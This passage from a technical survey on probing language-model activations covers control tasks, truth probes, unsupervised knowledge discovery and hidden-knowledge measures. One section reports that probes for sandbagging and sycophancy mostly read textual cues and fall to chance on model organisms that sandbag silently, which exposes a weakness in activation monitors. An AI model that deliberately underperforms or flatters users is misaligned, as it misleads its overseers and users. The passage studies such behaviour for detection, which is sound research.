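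The real tags have their shortest code at the first layer, where accuracy is also highest. By both measures, then, parts of speech are easiest to read from the first layer, even though the gap between real and random tags is larger at the second.

### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a probe should be weak. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between an activation *R* and a property *A*. A probe's average cost in bits per label, H_q(*A* | *R*), is the true remaining uncertainty H(*A* | *R*) plus a penalty for the probe's imperfect predictions. The penalty is never negative, so

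I(*R*; *A*) ≥ H(*A*) − H_q(*A* | *R*)

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information that the activations contain about a property. The best-performing probe gives the tightest bound, so using a weaker one only makes the estimate worse. Hewitt and Liang ask whether the activations encode a property or the probe has learned the task. On this view, these are not real alternatives, because a probe can only learn the task from information that the activations contain.

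They also criticise the control task. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the probe never has to use the context and the ideal solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours ones that are bad at memorising, although learning a language involves memorising many words. In response to the errors with names like "Environmental Systems", they point out that the probe with a hidden layer made fewer errors overall.

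Pimentel and colleagues prefer to keep the real labels and reduce the information in the activation. They replaced each BERT activation with a fixed vector for the word, from a system called fastText, and measured how much more information about the labels the original activation contained. The activation almost certainly determines the word, so by the data processing inequality the difference can't be negative. For each estimate, they trained 50 nonlinear probes and kept the one that did best on validation data.

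BERT's activations reduced uncertainty about a word's part of speech more than the fixed word vectors did in only five of eleven languages, and the difference was less than 9% of the total uncertainty. In Turkish, BERT's activations left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, while the fixed word vectors left 0.23. For the type of link between two words, such as subject or object, BERT's activations did better in every language, but by at most 12%.

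The Turkish result cannot reflect the true mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such cases to limited training data, which makes the word hard to recover from BERT's activations. So even the best of 50 powerful probes partly measured how easy the information is to extract. A perfect probe would be no better for studying BERT, because BERT's activations contain as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, so the probe's score would depend only on the language. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that future work concentrate on ease of extraction.

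The main reply to the argument for using the most powerful probe is that a restricted probe tests whether a later layer could pick up a property with a simple readout, whereas the most powerful probe tests whether anyone could recover it at all. Measuring description length is a partial compromise, since it allows a large probe but penalizes it for the data or weights it needs.

### When activations make random tags easy

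Control tasks assume that success on random labels comes from the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case where this assumption gives the wrong answer. They placed 200 trainable vectors before the text and adjusted them so that GPT-2 would output the correct label, instead of fitting a classifier to its activations. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on both the trained model and a copy with random weights. The figures are accuracy in percent.

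| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the untrained model, the prompt did hardly better than always choosing the most common tag, which gives 12.6%, so it evidently can't learn the task on its own. Yet on the trained model it has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent controls. Here, though, the prompt seems to learn the least by itself of the three methods when tested on the untrained model, but the most when tested with random tags.

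The last column explains the disagreement. Accuracy on random tags depends on the model as well as the method, since all three methods did much worse on the untrained model. Words are easier to identify from the trained model's activations, which helps any method that has to memorise a tag for each word. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the activations more than the probe. The prompt is an unusual case because it changes the model's calculation, but the two ordinary probes also did worse on the untrained model.

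*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout training in two Pythia models, both for the length of a word's grammatical link and for its depth in the parse tree. The control task only requires identifying the word, which a linear probe could do easily, whereas link length and depth depend on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training. A negative value here means that words are easier to read from the activations than parse trees, which leaves open whether the model represents parse trees.

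### Fitting the control to the problem

Many studies use a simpler control, in which they shuffle the labels across all examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that this reduced average accuracy on a three-way task to 0.332, almost exactly chance, from between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels. For quantities, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, convert the comparison into an error reduction:

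1 − (error on the real task ÷ error on the shuffled task)

When a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities from the larger BERT model's activations, its average error was 55.5% smaller than with shuffled coordinates.

Shuffling every label separately is a much weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's control task. Their task gives each word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe that memorises the tags also does well on new sentences. Individually shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to new examples, so even a probe with unlimited capacity would score at chance on them. Shuffling can reveal a leak between training and test data, but it is little help in judging what the probe could have memorised. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore adds other comparisons, including a probe that sees only 64 random combinations of the activation's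 components.

A better control preserves the regularity the researcher is worried about and randomises the rest. In sequences, this is often position, because some labels are more common early or late. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes controls that move the whole series of labels from one sequence to another, so each position keeps its usual mix of labels. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes scored about 0.242, the same as guessing from position alone, while the real probes reached 1.000.

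Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed two controls for position in a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the same questions with two prompts, one asking for reasoning and one for the answer alone. They copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into the last token of the answer-only prompt and checked whether the model then answered correctly. They trained a linear probe to predict this result from the copied activation, keeping all activations from a question in the same data split.

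Copying works more often for activations from early in the reasoning than for later ones. A probe could therefore do well by estimating how far into the reasoning a token is. In the first control, every position gets one random label, so the probe has to recognise positions and memorise their labels. The second control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. If copying works for 60 of the 200 activations at the tenth token, 60 are still labelled as working after the shuffle, but they are a random 60. The probe can then learn only how often copying works at each position. The table gives the average AUROC over 25 tasks.

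| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The first control shows that the probes can read position to some extent. The second shows that position doesn't help much in predicting the real labels, so it can't account for most of the real probe's score. The real probe beat the second control on all 25 tasks for both models, though for Qwen on questions about causes its AUROC was 0.524, only 0.042 above the control's.

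These controls don't rule out every shortcut. If copying works at many positions for easy questions and at few for hard ones, a probe could do well by recognising easy questions. Shuffling labels within a position also destroys that pattern, so a probe that relied on it would still outperform the control. Shuffling the labels among the tokens of each question would test for this shortcut, because it preserves how often copying works for that question.

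## Checking that the probe reads the property and not a cue

A probe can pass every check on memorisation and still predict its labels from a cue, such as statement length, that correlates with the property in the data. A control task won't expose this, because the probe has learned a real pattern rather than memorised the labels. Truth is a good test case because true statements also tend to be familiar, probable and widely believed.

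### Topics the probe has never seen

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. For five topics, they took true statements from tables of facts and made false ones by substituting a value from another row, for example by giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. For the sixth, they asked ChatGPT for well-known scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked the statements. They ran the statements through two language models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7b, and trained a nonlinear probe with three hidden layers on the activations at the last word.

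They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't rely on facts or phrases specific to one topic. The table gives accuracy in percent for the best layer of each model. About half the statements were true.

| Topic held out | OPT-6.7b | LLaMA-2-7b | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.3 | 92.2 | 53.6 |
| Inventions | 72.7 | 89.4 | 55.4 |
| Chemical elements | 62.0 | 69.4 | 56.5 |
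| Animals | 60.6 | 77.7 | 52.3 |
| Companies | 81.2 | 86.6 | 55.3 |
| Scientific facts | 68.2 | 82.5 | 53.0 |
| Average | 71.0 | 83.0 | 54.3 |

Azaria and Mitchell produced the last column by fitting the same kind of classifier to sentence vectors from BERT. These vectors reflect the wording but not the activations of the two larger models, so this classifier serves as a surface baseline. Its low scores suggest that no cue in the wording carries over between topics. The scores in the other two columns are slightly too high because Azaria and Mitchell chose the layer with the best test score out of five.

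A probe for truth might only be reading how probable the text is. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability more than ten thousand times that of "The world is round and rotates", but a probe on its activations scored the first statement 0.03 for truth and the second 0.62. A broader test compared the probability of each statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that". Choosing the more probable version gave the right answer 55.9% of the time on average, but 68.8% of the time for statements about companies.

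The probes were less accurate on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, they were right 56% to 64% of the time, depending on the layer, because they classed too many statements as true. When Azaria and Mitchell chose a new cut-off using 30% of these statements, the best layer reached 71% on the rest and BERT reached 57%. So the probes' ranking of statements transferred to the new material better than the cut-off did.

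### A truth direction without labels

Labels restrict a truth probe to claims that people can check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had proposed a way around this restriction, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the rule that a claim and its negation can't both be true. It works as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once by "No" (*x*⁻).
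2. Record the activation at the last token of each text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".
4. Find a linear probe *p*, with outputs between 0 and 1, that minimises the loss below.

average of [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, so by itself it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything. The second term prevents this by penalising the smaller probability, which pushes it towards zero, but without the first term it would allow 0 for both. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a first term of 0.01 and a second of 0.04, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 and 0.25.

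Without step 3, a probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would have a loss of zero. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which fits a probe without labels, on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and questions about short passages. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had trained on most of the datasets), CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each answer came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a good deal of what a linear probe can read. A CCS direction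 fitted to product reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, so it is unlikely that CCS had only found a quirk of each dataset.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This had a large effect only on UnifiedQA, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8% on activations from the model's encoder, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on those from its decoder, which is closer to the output. The encoder result makes it look as if the model kept the right answer internally while giving a wrong one, but starting with correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop in the model's accuracy may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the wrong answers.

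### From numbers to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark tested transfer between statements that differ in form as well as topic. They used statements about cities, translations of Spanish words, and comparisons of numbers. They also negated the city and translation statements, and made opposite versions of the comparisons by replacing "larger" with "smaller".

The negated versions help separate truth from probability. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to its text was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and 0.95 for translations. With "not" in the sentence, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country.

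The directions that separated true from false statements differed between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for plain and negated statements about cities were roughly perpendicular at layer 12 and aligned in later layers. The directions for "larger" and "smaller" statements were opposite in that model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter one. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature, such as how closely two things are associated, can correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another.

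Suppose, for example, that the first component of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't. Among plain statements, the true ones are at (1, 1) and the false ones at (−1, −1), so the difference between the class means is (2, 2). Among negated statements, the true ones are at (1, −1) and the false ones at (−1, 1), so the difference is (2, −2), which is perpendicular to the first. A probe with weights (2, 2) therefore gives every negated statement a score of 0. If the second component were twice as large, the probe's weights would be (2, 4), and it would score false negated statements above true ones. When the training set contains equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the second component averages to 0 in both classes, so the difference is (2, 0) and the probe reads only truth.

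Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, some using "larger" and others "smaller", correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish translations. The two kinds of statement have so little in common that it is hard to imagine a cue in the wording that both share.

Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to text that makes no factual claims, labelled by whether its last token was the most probable or the hundredth most probable. At telling true statements from false ones, these probes did well on plain translations but worse than chance on datasets where probable text tends to be false. The truth probes must therefore have read something besides probability.

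Changing the activations gave a less clear answer. The researchers tested two directions by adding each to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations on false translations. The mean-difference direction from plain and negated statements about cities closed 85% of the gap between the model's responses to false and true statements, and the one from merely probable text closed 70%. Plain translations were a poor choice for telling the two directions apart, because truth and probability almost coincide for them.

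### Failure on the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell reported their probe's scores for a few extra statements. Two of them, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", contain a negation and are false. The probe correctly gave both low scores, but a probe that treated negation as a sign of falsehood would have done the same.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested negation properly in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA 30b, a larger model, and negated some of the statements about companies and scientific facts. About half the statements were again true. The table gives accuracy in percent at layer 56 of 60.

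| Topic | Plain statements, topic held out | Negated statements, same training | Negated statements, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Companies | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |

Five of the six probes trained only on plain statements, across three layers and two topics, did worse than chance on negated ones. A probe that ignored "not" completely should get about 18% of the negated scientific facts right, since it would be wrong wherever it had been right on the plain version. The actual accuracy was 37%, which suggests that the probe read a mixture of truth and something that negation leaves unchanged, as in the two-component example.

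For the last column, the training data also included negated statements from the other topic and the plain versions of the test statements. This test is harder than it looks because a probe that has memorised a plain statement will tend to misclassify its negation, but a probe that read only truth would still have classified the negations correctly.

Marks and Tegmark's results, published a few months later, partly address this problem. They show that a linear probe can handle negation in a large enough model if its training data include negated statements. But a probe trained only on statements without negation may still fail on negated ones, even if it does well on new topics.

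Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that better data can fully solve the problem. Researchers can train only on statements they can label with confidence, which excludes controversial and ambiguous ones. Within that range, "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and "true and socially acceptable to assert". More varied data can rule out some of these alternatives, but ruling out all of them would require statements that nobody can label reliably.

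### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

CCS needs no labels, but Levinstein and Herrmann could not get it to work on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Their probes reached a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At layer 56, the average output was 0.99 for sentences without a negation and 0.01 for sentences with one, so the probe had mostly learned to detect "not". Subtracting each group's average activation should have prevented this, but these figures come from a probe with a hidden layer, which can pick up differences that remain after the averages match. A linear probe is less able to do this, though Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results with the other methods they tried.

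Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss alone can't single out truth. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, a probe gets the lowest possible loss, zero, if it outputs 1 for *x*⁺ and 0 for *x*⁻ when the question has the feature, and the reverse when it doesn't. The loss is zero because the two outputs always add up to one and the smaller is always zero. They also proved, for a symmetrical version of the loss, that for any CCS probe and any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

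The proofs don't show that a linear probe would find such a solution in real activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews followed by the label "positive" or "negative", and randomly added "Banana" to half the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at predicting the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted the added word with 100% accuracy.

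This result also shows that the model had already computed some combination of the added word and the label. To predict the word, a linear probe has to score "positive" above "negative" for one word and below it for the other. That is an exclusive-or of the word and the label, which a linear probe cannot compute from the two separately.

In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a random opinion of each review. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may instead be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the label at the end. A third experiment avoided this ambiguity by leaving out Alice's opinion on the text in question. Earlier examples in the prompt showed that she always gives wrong answers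 about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics.

Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, so the right answers were still linearly decodable, but CCS had found a more prominent direction. Results from Burns and colleagues also suggest that CCS depends on prominence. They took the direction in which the differences between paired activations varied most, without a consistency rule, and reached 70.1%, close to the 71.2% for CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the underlying assumption: subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, and CCS works if the next most prominent one is knowledge.

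One reply is to add more consistency rules. Levinstein and Herrmann had already given a reason why this won't be enough. For any claim *x* and any property *P*,

Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not *x* or not *P*) = 1

"True and commonly believed" satisfies the rule for negation just as well as "true" does. Adding other rules of probability excludes some alternatives, but not, for example, the beliefs of a consistent person the model is imitating. Burns has suggested that a model has only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting internet text requires keeping track of what different groups and famous people believe. Neither side's experiments have settled the question.

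### Why a model might encode truth

If researchers knew why a model represents truth, they could better predict where a truth probe will fail. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer transformer in which a linear truth direction appears during training. Its training data grouped true statements together and false statements together. The network memorised individual facts in a few steps but took much longer to learn to separate true from false, which helped it predict later tokens. Experiments on pretrained language models supported this account.

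On this explanation, the direction is useful because it indicates what kind of text will follow. It would then plausibly track whether the surrounding text is reliable, and a single false sentence in an otherwise accurate article might be harder to detect than the same sentence alone. Most of these studies test probes only on separate statements, so they can't reveal that weakness.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise the assumptions behind existing truth probes and propose a probe with more than two classes. A yes-or-no probe has to class every statement as true or false, even one about a town the model has never encountered. Cheang and colleagues, in a 2026 paper cited in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge,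 not whether a statement is true. If so, truth probes should tend to catch errors about unfamiliar subjects but miss common misconceptions, which a model can recall as easily as facts.

### When the text states the answer

Probes for a model's behaviour have a more obvious problem, because the text often describes the behaviour. In examples of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, a researcher may have instructed the model to answer badly, or the model may have written in its reasoning that it would. A probe can then detect these words without detecting anything the model leaves unsaid.

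The 2026 study *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured this effect for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Removing the text that revealed the behaviour lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained model organisms, which are models deliberately given a property to test methods of detecting it. These models showed the behaviour without ever stating it.

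| Behaviour | AUROC with unfiltered text | AUROC on models that don't verbalise it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |

For sandbagging, the probe did no better than chance when the models didn't mention the behaviour, which is when a monitor that reads activations would be most useful. The text may not explain the whole gap, because the extra training could also have changed how the models represent sandbagging. A different probe might still detect it. But the unfiltered 0.89 clearly can't be used to estimate how well a probe detects sandbagging that a model doesn't mention.

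*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. When the researchers removed the most predictive words, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is far below chance (0.5), so the edited text still differed between the classes, but the probe now tended to score benign requests higher than malicious ones.

### Five checks

The easiest check is a surface baseline, which is best run before fitting any probe. This is typically logistic regression on word counts, text length and final punctuation, trained and tested on the same data as the probe and tuned as carefully. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the dataset can't show that the probe reads more than surface features, though the probe may do so. If the baseline does much worse, those features don't explain the probe's score. The baseline should be too simple to compute the property itself.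 A large language model trained on the same labels may encode the fact that Baghdad is in Iraq, so its success on statements about cities would not be evidence of a cue. To support a claim of hidden knowledge, the probe must also beat scores computed from the outputs of the model being probed.

Matched pairs remove cues by design. For example, in the statements "Paris is in France", "Tokyo is in Japan", "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France", each name occurs once in a true statement and once in a false one, so any classifier that sums a score for each word has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A classifier can still use the association between city and country. Adding the four negated statements removes that cue, because a city then appears with its own country in half of the true statements and half of the false ones. *The Illusion of Intent* applies the same principle to malicious and harmless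 requests that share their vocabulary.

To test whether a probe reads a cue instead of the truth, a researcher can add an opinion to every example, make it agree with the truth in a random half, and score the probe against both the truth and the opinion. A probe trained with labels should be fitted to the original text and tested on the altered text. CCS should be both fitted to and tested on the altered text, because the opinion could lead it to choose the wrong direction during fitting. If a probe's predictions match the opinion, rewording the opinion (for example, "Alice walked out halfway through" instead of "Alice thinks it is negative") shows whether the probe was only matching words.

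A random split leaves the same cues in the training and test data, so the fourth check is to hold out whole categories from training. These should differ from the training data in form as well as topic, since Azaria and Mitchell's probes worked on new topics, but Levinstein and Herrmann's version then failed on statements containing "not". Form matters for other properties too. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that probes for whether a model recognizes a test mostly respond to the format of standard tests. The score for each category matters as well as the average. Azaria and Mitchell's results for LLaMA-2-7b average 83%, but the score for chemical elements is 69%.

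Finally, the researcher removes any text that states the answer, such as an instruction to behave in a certain way or reasoning that mentions the behaviour. The model then has to process the shortened text from the beginning. Leaving out only the activations at the removed tokens isn't enough, because attention has already carried their content to later ones. If the instruction caused the behaviour, removing it may also stop the behaviour, which would make the old labels wrong. In that case, the researcher needs a model that shows the behaviour without the instruction, such as a model organism.

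## Comparing the probe with what the model says

Even a probe that passes all these checks must be more accurate than the model's own output to support the claim that the model's activations contain information that its output does not state. A researcher can compare the probe with the printed answer, with the scores the model assigns to possible answers, or with the model's reply when asked to check an answer. The probe's advantage can be large in one of these comparisons and almost zero in another.

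In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues probed the tokens that contain the answer and reported that models sometimes encode the right answer while generating a wrong one, according to Villuri, Shaik and Doboli's *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026). In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues consider such results a hint rather than proof, because a probe that judges answers one at a time may only be detecting uncertainty. It can detect that a model is guessing and so class the answer as wrong, even if nothing in the activations points to the right one.

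### Scoring all the answers to a question

Gekhman and colleagues therefore compare different answers to the same question. They pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and count how many pairs a score puts in the right order:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

A question can have several correct answers, such as "NYC" and "New York City". A question with two correct answers and three wrong ones gives six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

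| Answer | Probe's score | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, first wording | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Correct, second wording | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Wrong, first | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, second | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Wrong, third | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The probe scores the first correct answer above all three wrong ones and the second above two of them, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. Token probability puts the first correct answer above two wrong ones and the second above one, so K is 3/6, or 0.50. The relative gap between the two K values is 67%.

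For a single question, K is the same as AUROC except that ties count as failures. Over many questions the two can differ a lot, because K only compares answers to the same question. A probe can raise its AUROC over a whole dataset, but not its K, by giving high scores to any answer to an easy question.

By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its activations has a clearly higher average K than every score computed from its output. Nobody can test every possible output score. Gekhman and colleagues tested three:

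- the probability that the model generates the answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities;
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length;
- P(True), for which they show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability of the reply that means "correct".

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions, which asked who a person's spouse is, who wrote a book, which record label a musician is on or which company makes a product. The answers are hard to guess, and usually only one is right. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and a larger model from another family graded them. When the samples did not include the reference answer, which happened for 64% of questions, the researchers added it.

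The probe was a logistic regression on the activation after the model had read the question and an answer. Its training data came from 2,000 other questions, nearly all of which the model could answer. For each question, the model's correct answer was the positive example and a wrong answer sampled from the same model was the negative one. If the data had included many questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect those questions instead of wrong answers.

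The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best of the three output scores, so these models were better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one. Much of the knowledge that seems hidden when Llama generates answers is visible in its outputs when it has to check them.

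### The maker of the Volvo B58

Gekhman and colleagues give the scores for one question, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name. The table shows Gemma's scores.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
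| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

K measures only the order of the scores, so the probe gets all eight pairs right even though it scores both correct answers below 0.5 and would reject them at the usual cut-off.

A shortcut that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would also reach a K of 1 on this example, because both correct answers repeat "Volvo" from the question and none of the wrong ones do. The researchers removed questions that contain the whole correct answer, but this one contains part of it. The same shortcut could work for questions about married couples, who often share a surname. None of the three competing scores is a baseline that uses only surface wording, so it is unclear how much of the 40%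 this shortcut could explain.

### Answers the models never gave

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure is 7.2% when counting only questions where no sampled answer was correct in any wording and the model gave the true answer a probability below 0.01.

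This is too often to be luck. The researchers' counts for the questions about spouses imply roughly 200 different answers per question, so random scores would rank a particular answer first only 0.5% of the time. The probe's positive training examples were also answers the model had chosen as most probable, so a probe that had merely learned to detect probable answers would have ranked the missing ones low. A cue such as a shared surname could still have helped.

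The practical gain was small. When the models chose the most probable next token at each step, they answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the samples had always included the true answer. Gemma had the widest gap in K but improved the least, from 22.7% to 23.7%, and choosing its answers by token probability already gave 23.2%. K gives equal weight to pairs far down the list, whereas only the top answer matters when a model replies.

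Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of missing answers, because the correct option is always in the prompt. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares two linear probes. One predicts which option the model will choose, and is often more than 90% accurate. The other predicts the correct option. It is consistently more accurate than the model's own choices, and its accuracy rises sharply after the middle layers. The activations therefore contain both the model's choice and an answer that is more often correct. But models favour options in certain positions, as Villuri and colleagues point out, and a researcher can correct for this preference without looking at any activations.

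### Which tools a request needs

An assistant that uses software tools has to work out what a request involves. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a model's own description of a request. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything, such as a booking. For instance, adding a tip to a restaurant bill and entering the total in an expense report needs no outside information, but it needs calculation and changes the report.

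They trained a linear probe for each of the three labels on 1,600 requests, using the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its reply. They also gave each model the label definitions and four labelled examples, and asked it to state the three labels. The table shows the percentage of 920 new requests for which all three labels were right. The text-only classifier was trained on the same 1,600 requests but saw only short runs of words and characters.

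| Model | Probe | Text-only classifier | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02 | 85.98 | 68.04 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.50 | 85.98 | 59.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.78 | 85.98 | 69.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.50 | 85.98 | 54.35 |

For Llama, the probes were right and the model's answer was wrong on 29.6% of the requests, while the reverse was true on 3.6%. But the text-only classifier also beat Llama's answers, by 18 percentage points, and the probes beat the classifier by only 8. Much of the gap between the probes and the answers may therefore come from the probes having 1,600 labelled examples while Llama had four.

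The labels depend partly on conventions that examples help to explain. "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user plans to book a room, because the label is based only on the verbs in the request. Four examples also can't cover all eight combinations of labels. Llama's answers were nearly as accurate as the probe's on whether a request changes something (98.04% against 99.24%), but much less accurate on whether it needs outside information (78.80% against 97.28%). The second label is harder to define because it depends on what information the model already has.

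Choo and colleagues acknowledge that the probes and the prompt had unequal access, and that other prompts might get the same labels from the models. They also tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading wording. One request states how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, then asks for that number. Llama's probes got all three labels right for 60.45% of these requests, compared with at most 38.64% for the text-based classifiers, so the activations contain more than the cues those classifiers used. The study did not test the models' own answers on these requests, and it doesn't show that the models cannot state the labels.

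### Errors planted in earlier steps

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and the model had to continue from the wrong answer. They trained a linear probe to detect whether the prompt contained a planted error.

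The probe's AUROC at its best layer was between 0.985 and 0.997 for all five models tested, one of which was another model with written reasoning switched on. The best measure of uncertainty computed from the models' output reached only 0.694. None of the four models without written reasoning expressed doubt in any of its 258 responses. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models nearly always gave one of two extreme values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at either value.

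Some of the probe's success comes from the numbers and units in the prompt. With activations averaged over all tokens, the probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0. Layer 0 holds only each token's starting vector, before attention has combined any of them, so the average reflects which tokens the prompt contains but no arithmetic. The network hasn't processed anything at that point, so the score doesn't fit Goel and colleagues' suggestion that the average picks up tokens from after the network has processed the error. Their main results are stronger because they mostly use the last token alone. At layer 0 this token gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the score rises by about 0.4 in the next layer. Probes trained on four kinds of error also detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91 in every model.

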